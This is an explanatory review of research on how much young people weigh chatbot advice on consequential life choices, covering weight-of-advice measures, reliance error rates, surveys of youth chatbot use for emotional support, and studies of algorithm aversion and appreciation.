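# How much young people defer to AI advisors on consequential life choices

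## What does it mean to defer to advice, and how is it measured?

Young people ask chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, about degree courses, first jobs, money, symptoms, and whether to leave a partner. Some of these questions involve consequential life choices, which are hard to reverse and shape later years. Whether an AI advisor helps a young person with such a choice depends on how sound the advice is and how much weight they give it. Research on how people weigh advice is older than these chatbots, and most of the evidence on AI advice now comes from studies that use its methods. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, covers 143 studies in this field.

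Deference means moving one's judgment or choice towards an advisor's recommendation because the advisor gave it. If a chatbot recommends nursing to a student who already planned to study it, the student agrees with the chatbot but has not deferred to it. Asking for advice is not deferring either. A person can ask and not trust the answer, trust it and form no plan, or form a plan and never act on it. Studies often measure one of these steps and report it as another. Both adolescents (about 10 to 17) and young adults (about 18 to 25) count as young, but most experiments have tested only adults.

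### A judge-advisor experiment, step by step

To tell whether advice changed someone's answer, experimenters need to know what the person thought beforehand, so they usually ask twice. In a judge-advisor experiment, the participant, called the judge, first makes an estimate alone, such as the distance between two cities or the calories in a meal. The judge then sees an advisor's estimate, sometimes with information about who the advisor is, and gives a final estimate. Some experiments pay a cash bonus for accuracy. The advisor may be an expert, another participant or an algorithm, and doesn't have to give reasons for the estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 samples of this kind, and in 111 of them the judges interacted with their advisors through a computer.

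The standard score is the weight of advice (WOA), the share of the distance to the advice that the judge travels:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a student guesses that graduates of a certain course earn 30,000 a year, a chatbot estimates 40,000, and the student settles on 34,000. The student has moved 4,000 of the 10,000 between the first guess and the chatbot's estimate, so the weight of advice (WOA) is 0.4. It would be 0 if the student had kept the first guess and 1 if the student had adopted the chatbot's estimate.

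The score is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and it is unstable when the two are close. Bailey and colleagues point out that researchers typically score a move away from the advice as 0, which treats people who move away from the advice like those who ignore it and raises the average. The same average can also result from very different behaviour. A mean of 0.4 could come from a group in which everyone moves two fifths of the way towards the advice, or from one in which 40% copy the advice and the rest ignore it. This difference matters to anyone worried about young people handing their decisions over.

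### How much weight should advice get?

Is 0.4 a lot? That depends on how good the student and the chatbot are at estimating salaries, and a little algebra shows how. Treat each estimate as the true salary plus an error. Assume that both errors average out to zero over many questions, so that neither party is biased, and that they are independent, so that the student's error gives no hint of the chatbot's. If the student puts weight w on the advice and 1 − w on the first estimate, the expected squared error of the final answer is

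(1 − w)² × V_own + w² × V_advisor

where V_own and V_advisor are the error variances, the average squared error of each party. The first term shrinks as w grows and the second swells. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, at −2(1 − w)V_own + 2w V_advisor = 0, which gives

best w = V_own / (V_own + V_advisor)

Bates and Granger published this kind of weighting for pairs of economic forecasts in 1969. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that, with this weighting, the combined forecast has an error variance no greater than that of the best single forecast.

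The student is typically off by 10,000. If the chatbot is typically off by 5,000, the best weight on its advice is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8 (with the variances in millions). If the chatbot is typically off by 20,000, the best weight is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2. The student who moved 0.4 of the way therefore moved too little in the first case and too much in the second. With the better chatbot, moving 0.4 of the way cuts the typical error from 10,000 to about 6,300, whereas a weight of 0.8 would have cut it to about 4,500. With the worse chatbot, it leaves the typical error at 10,000, the same as if the student had ignored the advice.

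When a person and an advisor are equally good estimators, the person should give both estimates equal weight. Much of the literature therefore treats 0.5 as the rational weight for advice, but that figure is right only for equals. More generally, an advisor's influence should be proportionate, meaning that it rises and falls with the advisor's reliability (how often, or how closely, the advisor is right on that kind of question) relative to the person's own.

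The best weight changes if the student's and chatbot's errors are correlated, as they may be when both have relied on the same outdated salary page. If C is the covariance of the two errors, the best weight becomes (V_own − C) / (V_own + V_advisor − 2C). With a correlation of 0.5, the good advisor's best weight rises from 0.8 to 1 and the poor advisor's falls from 0.2 to 0, because the weaker estimate no longer adds anything useful to the stronger one. When the student and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5, but the typical error falls only from 10,000 to about 8,700, compared with about 7,100 if the errors were independent. Systematic error also changes the best weight. If the good chatbot also overstated every salary by 10,000, and the student did not know to subtract that, its best weight would fall from 0.8 to about 0.44.

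### When the advice is a choice

A person choosing between medicine and law cannot move partway toward the advice, so researchers measure deference in such choices by the switch rate. This is how often people change to the advised option when their first choice differs from it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance on an AI similarly, as the probability of following its recommendation when it differs from the person's own choice. The restriction to disagreements is essential because some studies report how often final choices match the advice, which also counts people who had already chosen that option. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the advice.

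Neither a switch rate nor a WOA shows whether people moved towards advice when they should have. Where a question has a right answer, researchers therefore add two error rates. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. In a hypothetical example, 100 students at each of two schools disagree with a chatbot about whether a given course leads to a professional licence. At each school, the chatbot is right in 50 cases and the student is right in the other 50. At the first school, 35 students switch to right advice and 5 to wrong advice. At the second, 20 switch to right advice and 20 to wrong advice. Both schools have a switch rate of 40%, but the first has an over-reliance rate of 10% and an under-reliance rate of 30%, while the second has rates of 40% and 60%. Students at the second school are equally likely to switch whether the advice is right or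 wrong.

Published error rates are hard to compare because researchers count errors differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten compared only the final answer with the advice, while another ten tracked the change from first answer to last. If a student starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, the first method counts this as over-reliance, but the second leaves the case out because the advice changed nothing.

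Guo and colleagues have a deeper objection: over-reliance in this sense is judged in hindsight. Suppose an advisor is right in 80% of disagreements and a person can't tell which 80%. The person's best policy is to follow the advice every time, but this counts as over-reliance whenever the advice turns out to be wrong. The conventional count can also give contradictory results. In several experiments, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little, yet most of their counted mistakes were cases of accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues prefer to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the advisor too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases at a given overall rate. Telling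 people how accurate the AI is may fix the first, while the second may need better explanations or a reason to think harder.

The two error rates are still useful for describing what went wrong, but neither rate alone shows that a person was foolish to listen to the advice.

### Asking people about their deference

In many studies, researchers skip the before-and-after comparison and ask people what they think of an advisor or what they did with the advice. This method costs less, and it may be the only option for decisions that unfold over months.

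| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference between advisors | Whom people would turn to | Whether they would follow the answer |
| Rated quality of advice, or trust | How the advice comes across | Whether it changed a judgment, and whether it was right |
| Intention to follow | What people plan just after the advice | Whether the plan survives cost, delay and other people |
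| Self-reported following | Whether people remember acting as advised | Whether they would have done the same anyway |

Each gap in the right-hand column is large enough to matter. Raees and Papangelis observe that one person may trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them, while another may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. People also rely on AI to save time or effort, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, and this has little to do with trust. Ratings of the advice's quality are no better as a substitute for measuring deference. In a laboratory experiment, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, found that advice moved people's guesses regardless of how good they believed it to be.

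Self-reports of following advice are much more informative when the study includes a comparison group that received none. If 60% of advised students and 55% of unadvised students say they applied for an internship, the advice accounts for at most five percentage points, whatever the students believe about its influence.

### How far people move

The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues gives the best baseline for advice in general. Across 346 effect sizes from 17,296 participants, the pooled weight of advice (WOA) is 0.39, meaning that people moved on average 39% of the way from their initial estimate towards the advice. How the experimenters described the advisor mattered most. People moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

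These differences are smaller than they should be if the descriptions were true. In the salary example, the best weight ran from 0.2 to 0.8. The difference between the low and neutral figures is also uncertain. It was statistically significant in one model (p = 0.037), but Bailey and colleagues treat the two figures as equivalent in their discussion. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for weak results to go unpublished. Their correction for studies that may be missing lowers the three figures to roughly 29%, 36% and 41%.

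The meta-analysis cannot show whether people responded to the actual accuracy of the advice, because Bailey and colleagues could code it for only 35% of the effects and left it out of their main model. They found no effect of age, though only two of the studies had participants under 18.

In the meta-analysis, when the advisor was described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts of share prices or ratings of a service. So people seem to rely on others more when nobody can check the answer. This bears on life choices, but the meta-analysis examined only numerical estimates, not choices between options that differ in kind.

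Psychologists call the general tendency to give advice too little weight egocentric discounting, and they have several explanations for it. One is that people know their own reasons but not the advisor's, so their own estimate seems better supported. This fits the finding that people take more advice when a task is hard or when they know little about it. Risk aversion may also contribute, because people weigh the harm from bad advice more heavily than the benefit of good advice, and so treat a mediocre advisor like a poor one. Some people may resist advice because taking it makes them feel less independent. Many are also overconfident, but if that were the only cause, an honest comparison of their track record with the advisor's should eliminate the discounting.

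Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested that cure in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. They ran a judge-advisor experiment twice, first with 46 people (average age 23) and then with 43 (average age 25). On each trial, participants saw a cloud of dots for half a second, some of them moving in a common direction. They marked the direction, stated how likely their answer was to be right, saw an artificial advisor's answer and confidence, and then answered again before learning the truth. An answer counted as accurate if it fell within 10 degrees of the true direction. Each participant did 54 trials with each of seven advisors tailored to that participant. One advisor was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and one was 20 points less accurate. Two differed only in average confidence, two differed only in how well their confidence tracked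 their accuracy, and the last matched the participant on everything.

Overall, the advisors were as accurate as the participants, so the average weight participants gave the advice should have been close to 0.5, but it was 0.36. The advice still raised their accuracy from 42% to 51%. Underweighting reduced accuracy most when the advice was best. With the most accurate advisor, people gained 16 points but finished 6 points below that advisor and 12 points below a Bayesian model, which makes the best possible use of the same information. With the least accurate advisor, they lost no accuracy and came within a point of the model.

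Participants gave more weight to more accurate advisors, but they adjusted only about a third as much as they should have under the model. They gave almost as much extra weight to advisors who were more confident on average, although average confidence carried no information about who was right.

In the second experiment, a screen before each round showed participants how accurate they and the advisor had been, how confident each was on average, and how closely each one's confidence tracked accuracy. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.35 and weighted it no better overall than before, so ignorance of the advisor's skill cannot be the main cause. Zonca and colleagues instead point to two errors. People consistently prefer their own judgment, and they fail to apply what they know about an advisor to individual decisions. Il Sole 24 Ore's *With AI, there's plenty of advice available*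 compares the second error to telling oneself that the advisor knows more on average, but not this time.

Participants varied widely around these averages. The third who weighted advice worst gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisors and lost 4 points with the weakest. The third who weighted it best gained 13 points on average. Participants who used advice better also tended to have better metacognition, the ability to judge how likely one's own answer is to be right. People with low initial accuracy had the most room to improve, but they also tended to have poor metacognition, so they were likely to benefit least from advice.

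Judging dots on a screen is very different from choosing a degree. The participants learned the correct answer within seconds, 378 times, and their advisors had no manner, motives or fluent prose. There is little reason to expect people to weight advice better with less feedback, but they could easily overweight it instead of underweighting it. The design also leans towards underweighting because it makes everyone commit to an answer first. A sixteen-year-old who opens a chatbot with no view on a question has no first estimate, so WOA can't be calculated. Ibrahim and colleagues add that advice doesn't arrive at a single moment in a conversation with a chatbot. The person asks, rephrases and asks again, and the answers may shape how they frame the problem long before any recommendation appears.

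### Choices without a true value

All of these calculations require a correct answer against which to measure error. A question about graduate salaries has one, but the question of whether to study law, move abroad or end a relationship may not. Ibrahim and colleagues single out life choices, along with career and relationship advice, as areas without clear benchmarks for a correct answer. An experimenter can still record whether a student switches from nursing to law after talking to a chatbot, and the switch rate across many students is a good measure of influence. But the two error rates and the best weight have no meaning when there is no correct answer.

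Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging outcomes rather than answers, by asking whether the person reached their goal and how they were faring days or weeks later. That is sensible for a study plan or a difficult conversation. The outcome of a career choice takes years to emerge, though, and a student who chose law never finds out how nursing would have gone. The advice may also have changed what the student wants, in which case later satisfaction is a poor measure of the advice.

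Experimenters can still measure deference on the factual part of the choice. A student torn between law and nursing can be wrong about fees, entry odds, drop-out rates and pay, and for each of these an experimenter can compare the weight the student gives a chatbot's advice with the weight it deserves. The formula can't be applied to how much pay should matter relative to free evenings, because that question has no error variance, and what reliability could mean there is a separate problem.

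## How often do young people ask AI about important choices?

Young people can defer to a chatbot only on questions they bring to it, so the share who ask is a rough upper limit on the share it could sway. The clearest survey figures cover emotional support and mental health, which include break-ups and treatment decisions but mostly not degrees or jobs. Even for these topics, estimates of the share of young people who ask range from under 3% to about 40%, and much of that spread seems to come from how researchers asked and whom they surveyed.

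### American surveys

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults what they use chatbots for. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 10% use them "for emotional support or advice". Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives the share as 20% among people aged 18 to 29, 13% among those aged 30 to 49, and 4% or less among older adults. The youngest group had 723 respondents, so sampling error alone could move its figure by up to about four points either way. More of these young adults use chatbots for diet and fitness information (30%) and medical advice (27%) than for emotional support. Only 7% use them for companionship, so most of those who get emotional support from chatbots don't also use them for company.

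The most detailed American figures for younger people come from McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. In November 2025 they surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 from a standing national panel run by the research organisation RAND. They asked whether respondents had ever used a chatbot and, if so, whether they had ever asked one for advice about their mental health when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. After weighting, 19.2% of the whole sample had asked for such advice. McBain and colleagues call their respondents adolescents in their conclusion, but 40% of the weighted sample was 18 or older, and the share who had asked rises steeply with age, reaching 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21. In the unweighted counts, 83 of 448 respondents aged 15 to 17 had asked (19%), as had 23 of 229 aged 12 to 14 (10%). About one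 in twelve of all respondents asked for such advice at least monthly.

Pew's survey of teenagers gives a figure between those last two. Silberling (2026) reports in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 57% who use them to search for information and 54% who use them for help with schoolwork.

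### Two English surveys and two groups of students

The rate was far lower among students in English schools. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, analysed a survey that students completed in class between February and May 2025, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. Of 24,132 students, most of them aged 11 to 18, 662 (2.7%) had used an AI platform such as ChatGPT for mental health support in the past year. All but 52 of them (92%) had also found support elsewhere. The sample was not random, since it depended on which schools accepted an invitation, and a quarter of the students who agreed to take part stopped before they reached the question.

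Yet the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, puts the past-year figure at 25% in *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*. That estimate comes from a survey of nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. It is nine times the school estimate, although the two cover mostly the same country, the same length of time and overlapping ages.

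Surveys of university students also tend to give high figures. According to the University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026), a quarter of the 2,020 Bath students who answered a survey had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. Among students with very low wellbeing, it was more than a third. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 40.4% of a group of first-year applied psychology students (73 of roughly 180) had some experience of using chatbots for this purpose.

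| Source | Who answered | Period | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 723 US adults aged 18–29 | "Ever use" | Emotional support or advice, in a list of chatbot uses | 20% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students in England, mostly 11–18 | Past year | AI, in a list of sources of mental health support | 2.7% |
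| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 people aged 13–17 in England and Wales | Past year | AI chatbots for mental health support | 25% |
| University of Bath | 2,020 students at one university | Past six months | Generative AI for mental health support | About 25% |

### Why the figures differ so much

Estimates vary even more across the wider literature. A 2026 review by Bodner and colleagues found published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users, as Dolan (2026) notes in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*. The reviewers attributed much of the difficulty in comparing surveys to inconsistent definitions.

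Percentages of AI users can be confused with percentages of everyone. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, so the same answers to Pew's question amount to 10% of all adults or 20% of chatbot users. The figure for under-30s is also 20%, but it is a share of everyone in that age group, whether or not they use chatbots.

Age explains only part of the gap between the American and English figures. More than half of the English students were in the school years for ages 11 to 14, when asking is least common. If the Americans whom McBain and colleagues surveyed had been that young, their 19% would have fallen to roughly 14%, based on the unweighted counts for each age group. That is still five times the English figure. Age also can't explain the difference between the two English surveys. Even if all 662 students who had used AI had been over 14, they would have made up only about 6%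 of that older group.

The period each survey asked about probably explains little of the difference between their results. A question about "ever" includes more people than one about the past year, but ChatGPT has been public only since 2022, and the Youth Endowment Fund found 25% over a single year. The survey date probably matters more, because use has been growing fast. McBain's team found 13.1% in an earlier survey with slightly different wording, so their estimate rose by almost half in a year or less. They date that earlier survey to 2024, but Okechukwu and colleagues date it to February and March 2025. If the later date is right, the American survey overlapped with the English school survey, and growth can't explain the gap between 13.1% and 2.7%.

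The way the question was asked is probably the main reason the English figure is low compared with the American ones. Okechukwu and colleagues point out that many researchers ask people what they use AI for and include mental health among the possible uses. In their own survey, they instead asked students where they had gone for mental health support and listed AI beside options that ranged from websites to specialist services. A fifteen-year-old who asked ChatGPT how to handle a row with a friend might not think of this as mental health support, but could easily say yes to a question about advice when angry or stressed. This is a weaker explanation for the Youth Endowment Fund's 25%, because that figure is also about mental health support.

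Some of the remaining difference may come from who answers and where. Almost two thirds of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot about their mental health had told nobody. Students filling in a form in a classroom may be less willing to admit to it, although the English survey collected no names to encourage candour. A university survey could have the opposite bias if students who already use AI for support are more willing to answer questions about it.

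A reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a fifth of adolescents in the United States, and between a fifth and a quarter of young adults, have asked a chatbot for emotional or mental health advice. The range for England is wide, and narrowing it would require a survey that asks the same students both versions of the question.

### Degrees, jobs and advice in general

The share is much larger when young people are asked about advice in general rather than about mental health. In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice. But this includes anyone who had asked even once, and advice can mean anything from a recipe to whether to emigrate. Use was also fairly light in some countries. Nearly half of the young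 people in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI no more than a few times in the past month.

Pew's questions are more specific but leave out most consequential life choices. Its list of nine chatbot uses doesn't include choosing a course, a career or a place to live. A student who asked a chatbot to compare nursing with law would presumably say yes to searching for information, as 54% of under-30s did, but that category also covers trivial searches. The same student might or might not say yes to "emotional support or advice", depending on whether they thought "emotional" also described "advice". The figure for teenagers' schoolwork, also 54%, is no better a guide, because it covers help with assignments rather than advice about what to study. The share of young people who ask about degrees and first jobs could therefore be well above or well below 20%.

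### Young adults who feel dependent

Averages also hide the people who ask AI about nearly everything. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, asking what dependence on AI means and whether they felt it. Seventy-four somewhat or strongly agreed that they were dependent. They typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups.

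Some of the 74 participants described handing over decisions to chatbots. One felt a need to consult a chatbot before any decision. Another used chatbots for decisions about work, health and life, and others used them for relationship guidance or to choose a restaurant. Participants who knew someone they considered dependent gave similar accounts, including one of a parent who had asked a chatbot to plan their children's daily routine, down to bedtimes. Milton and colleagues call this delegation, in which the person hands over the thinking too, and distinguish it from using a chatbot to save time on a chore. Several participants said they had lost confidence in their own abilities from delegating.

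A quarter of Milton and colleagues' participants described themselves as dependent on AI, but this does not show that a quarter of young adults are. The researchers recruited through an internal newsletter for interns and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and they accepted only people who already used a chatbot at least once a week. Prolific participants also needed a perfect record on at least 20 earlier tasks. The researchers collected responses between June and August 2025, and did not count how many participants consulted a chatbot before making decisions. On existing questionnaires for AI dependence, even the 74 participants who called themselves dependent tended to disagree with statements meant to detect it. Milton and colleagues take this as a sign that the questionnaires, which borrow from research on addiction, miss what young adults mean by the term.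 It could equally mean that some participants used a strong word for a mild habit.

YouthREX's *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health, which classed 9% of the AI users among them as "emotionally entangled superusers". Bullying, violence at home and parents who put them down were common in this group, which suggests that the heaviest users include young people with few other sources of support. The label describes emotional involvement, so it doesn't show how many of them let a chatbot make decisions for them.

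### From asking to deferring

A poll for the pension provider Aegon came closer to measuring influence. Opinium surveyed 2,000 British adults in late July, and 48% of those aged 18 to 29 said AI had changed their mind about a decision, according to Financial Planning Today. In the same poll, 24% of this age group said they would feel comfortable discussing financial worries with AI, compared with 5% of people aged 62 to 80, but this doesn't show how many had actually done so.

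The 48% figure is self-reported, and a company published it as part of a campaign about how people think about money. It counts a decision about a pension the same as one about a pair of shoes, and someone whose mind AI changed once the same as someone who follows its advice every week. The poll didn't record what respondents intended before they consulted AI, so some may already have been wavering or have heard the same advice from a friend. Even accurate answers wouldn't show whether the changes were improvements. The poll suggests that AI influences many young adults' decisions at least occasionally, but it can't show how strongly.

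Surveys of whether young people ask AI for advice are even further from measuring deference. Among the young Americans who had asked a chatbot about their mental health, 92% called the advice at least somewhat helpful, but they could have said so of advice that confirmed what they already planned. Others may ask and stay wary. In June 2026, 49% of Americans under 30 told the Pew Research Center that chatbots hurt people who use them as support for loneliness. These surveys don't record what people would have chosen before asking, so they can't show how often people changed their choice after getting advice. A student who let a chatbot choose their degree looks the same in the data as one who asked out of curiosity and ignored the reply.

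## Does advice count for more or less when it comes from a machine?

Experimenters can test whether a chatbot influences people more or less than a teacher or a friend would by giving two groups the same advice and telling only one of them that a machine produced it. Surveys can't show this. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people give advice less weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation when they give it more. Two papers made these terms popular, and they seem at first to contradict each other. Both tested simple statistical methods rather than chatbots, but researchers still use them to interpret newer results.

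### Losing faith in an algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as university admissions officers. Participants saw eight facts about a real former business student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the student had ranked against classmates on grades, career success and similar measures. The researchers had also built a statistical model that made the same prediction from the same facts.

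Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and learned how each student had actually done. Others watched the model make 15 predictions or saw its predictions beside their own, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model was more accurate in all five studies. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and almost twice as large when they predicted airline traffic. But people who had seen the model make predictions bet on it less often than people who hadn't. Those who saw both the model's and the human's predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it outperform the human. The laboratory samples had average ages of 21 to 24, so the effect is not limited to older people who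 grew up without computers.

People seemed to hold errors against the model more than against themselves. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. People's confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference small enough to be chance, even though people made larger errors than the model. Inflated expectations of the model are probably only part of the reason, because people overestimated themselves too. In the airline task, people without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 US states exactly right, and it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, and participants got about 2.

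In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users have something like this control, because they can object to an answer or ask for another.

### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran judge-advisor experiments in which only the label on the advice differed. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound off, and guessed again. People who thought the estimate came from an algorithm had an average weight of advice (WOA) of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for people who thought it was the average guess of earlier participants.

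The gap was similar when people predicted where songs would place in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and how one stranger would judge another as a date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to forecast the dating result, and on average they expected people to give the human advice more weight. In the weight experiment, older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones did. The gap was also similar in a repeat with 154 people from a university's participant pool (median age 21).

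Participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to a person's, but still not enough. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice was one randomly chosen person's guess, while the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people. Logg and colleagues put the best weight at 0.5 for the single guess and 1 for the pooled one. Participants gave the single guess 0.24 and the pooled one 0.34, so they under-used the algorithm's advice by a wider margin than the person's.

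The 70 American national security professionals recruited by Logg and colleagues were less open to advice than lay people. They gave little weight to advice, whether it came from a person or an algorithm, and were less accurate than lay people who had received the algorithm's advice. Most young people choosing a degree or a first job are novices at that choice, so they probably respond to advice more like the lay participants.

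### How both results can be true

Logg's participants never found out how accurate the algorithm was. In Dietvorst's 2015 study, participants who saw the model make mistakes turned against it, while those who didn't either preferred it or were about evenly split. So the study doesn't show a general dislike of machines, although later writers have often cited it that way.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues reran Dietvorst's airline task without any feedback, 88% of people staked their bonus on the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but 66% did so over their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore confidence in oneself, which also makes people discount advice from humans.

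Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* relays another suggestion, that Logg's participants were deciding for other people, whereas people in studies of algorithm aversion were deciding for themselves. This can't explain why the two original papers differ, because Dietvorst's participants were also predicting how strangers had fared. The distinction could still matter for life choices, which people mostly make for themselves.

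Beliefs about what machines are good at explain further differences. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave people identical advice on four kinds of question, labelled with an icon of either a person or a computer. The computer's advice changed more answers when people guessed the period of a painting, the city in a photograph or a stranger's income bracket. The human's advice changed more answers when people judged whether online posts were sarcastic. This matched participants' beliefs, as between 62% and 67% thought AI was better than the average person at the first three tasks, and 80% thought people were better at spotting sarcasm. The label seems to have affected whether people used the advice at all, but among those who changed their answers, it made no detectable difference to how far they moved.

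Life choices look more like Logg's experiments than Dietvorst's, because people rarely find out how good the advice was. As Logg and colleagues note, someone who picks one partner or employee never sees how the other would have turned out. But a student may have seen the same chatbot get a maths problem wrong, and Dietvorst's results suggest that such errors could reduce its influence on other questions too.

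### Capability and personal treatment

In 2025 two teams pooled decades of experiments on how people respond to machines and humans doing the same job. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies. These contained more than 82,000 reactions to 93 kinds of decision, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Coders rated whether AI seems more capable than humans at each kind of decision and whether the decision seems to call for personal treatment.

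People preferred AI only where it seemed more capable than humans and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of predicting a product's sales. AI has matched or beaten people at diagnosing skin cancer, but patients want someone to consider their own case. People may also disagree about whether a task is personal, as when a recruiter sees sorting CVs as routine but the applicants see it as personal.

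These preferences are usually reported as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. In an analysis that excluded eight outliers, Qin and colleagues found that people preferred AI by 0.27 when it seemed more capable than humans and the decision did not call for personal treatment. When AI seemed more capable but the decision did call for personal treatment, people preferred humans by 0.43. That is about as strong as their preference for humans when AI seemed less capable (0.36 or 0.47, depending on the need for personal treatment). Believing that AI is more capable therefore does little to make people prefer it when they want personal treatment, although the figure of 0.43 rests on only 27 effect sizes. The team also tested how emotional a decision is in place of the need for personal treatment, but it did not predict when people would prefer AI.

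Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a random person judging a human would respond more favourably than a random person judging an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the source made no difference. The aversion has weakened over time, especially in judgments of competence, and has come close to zero in recent years. It was smaller in more realistic studies, and Zehnle and colleagues argue that much of it is an artefact of how researchers study it.

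The two syntheses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a body, such as robots, while MIT reports that people in Qin's data appreciated robots more than algorithms without a body. This hardly matters for chatbots, but it is a reminder that such averages depend on which studies are included. They also hide differences between people. *In Praise of Computation* found that people split about equally when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm across varied settings. Many changed their minds in the algorithm's favour after learning something about it, but many others did not.

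Qin's framework implies that people would resist AI advice on life choices, since few decisions seem more personal than whether to leave a partner or change degree. But none of the studies it lists dates from after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Jackson Lu, a co-author, told MIT that people often see AI as impersonal and working by rote. A chatbot that has spent an hour discussing a student's grades, parents and worries may not seem that way. If young people feel that a chatbot treats them as individuals, the framework could be right about what people want and still mispredict how they respond to chatbots.

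### From numbers to relationships

More recent evidence on stated preferences does fit the framework. Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, asked 283 adults with an average age of 35 whether they would rather get advice from a human or from AI. On a scale from 0 (strong preference for AI) to 100 (strong preference for a human), the average was above 50 for nine of ten topics. The exception was technology and software, at 46. Relationships scored highest, at 81, followed by personal development at 71. Career and education scored 66, health 65 and finance 63, while cooking was close to neutral at 54.

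Opinions varied widely. Career and education scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, so a fair number of participants must have preferred AI for that topic.

Experiments have also tested how a machine's forecasts influence people on several of these topics, and their results conflict with the other evidence.

| Topic | Stated preference in Osborne and Bailey (50 = none, 100 = human) | What happened when people received or chose forecasts |
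|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 81 | The algorithm's view of how a date would go got more weight than other people's (Logg and colleagues) |
| Career and education | 66 | People turned away from a model of students' success after seeing it err (Dietvorst and colleagues) |
| Finance | 63 | Advice labelled as AI changed more guesses about a stranger's income (Vodrahalli and colleagues) |
| Entertainment | 59 | The algorithm's song chart forecasts got more weight than other people's (Logg and colleagues) |

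One explanation is that people say they prefer human advice but follow the machine's anyway. Another is that participants in the experiments made predictions about strangers, whereas people asked about "relationships" probably think of their own. The studies can't separate these explanations because researchers mostly measured how much advice influenced people on questions with numerical answers, and which adviser people preferred on questions without them.

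A life choice usually raises both factual questions and questions of personal fit. People readily take a machine's advice on the factual ones, such as pay and the chances of getting in, but most say they would rather ask a human which life would suit them.

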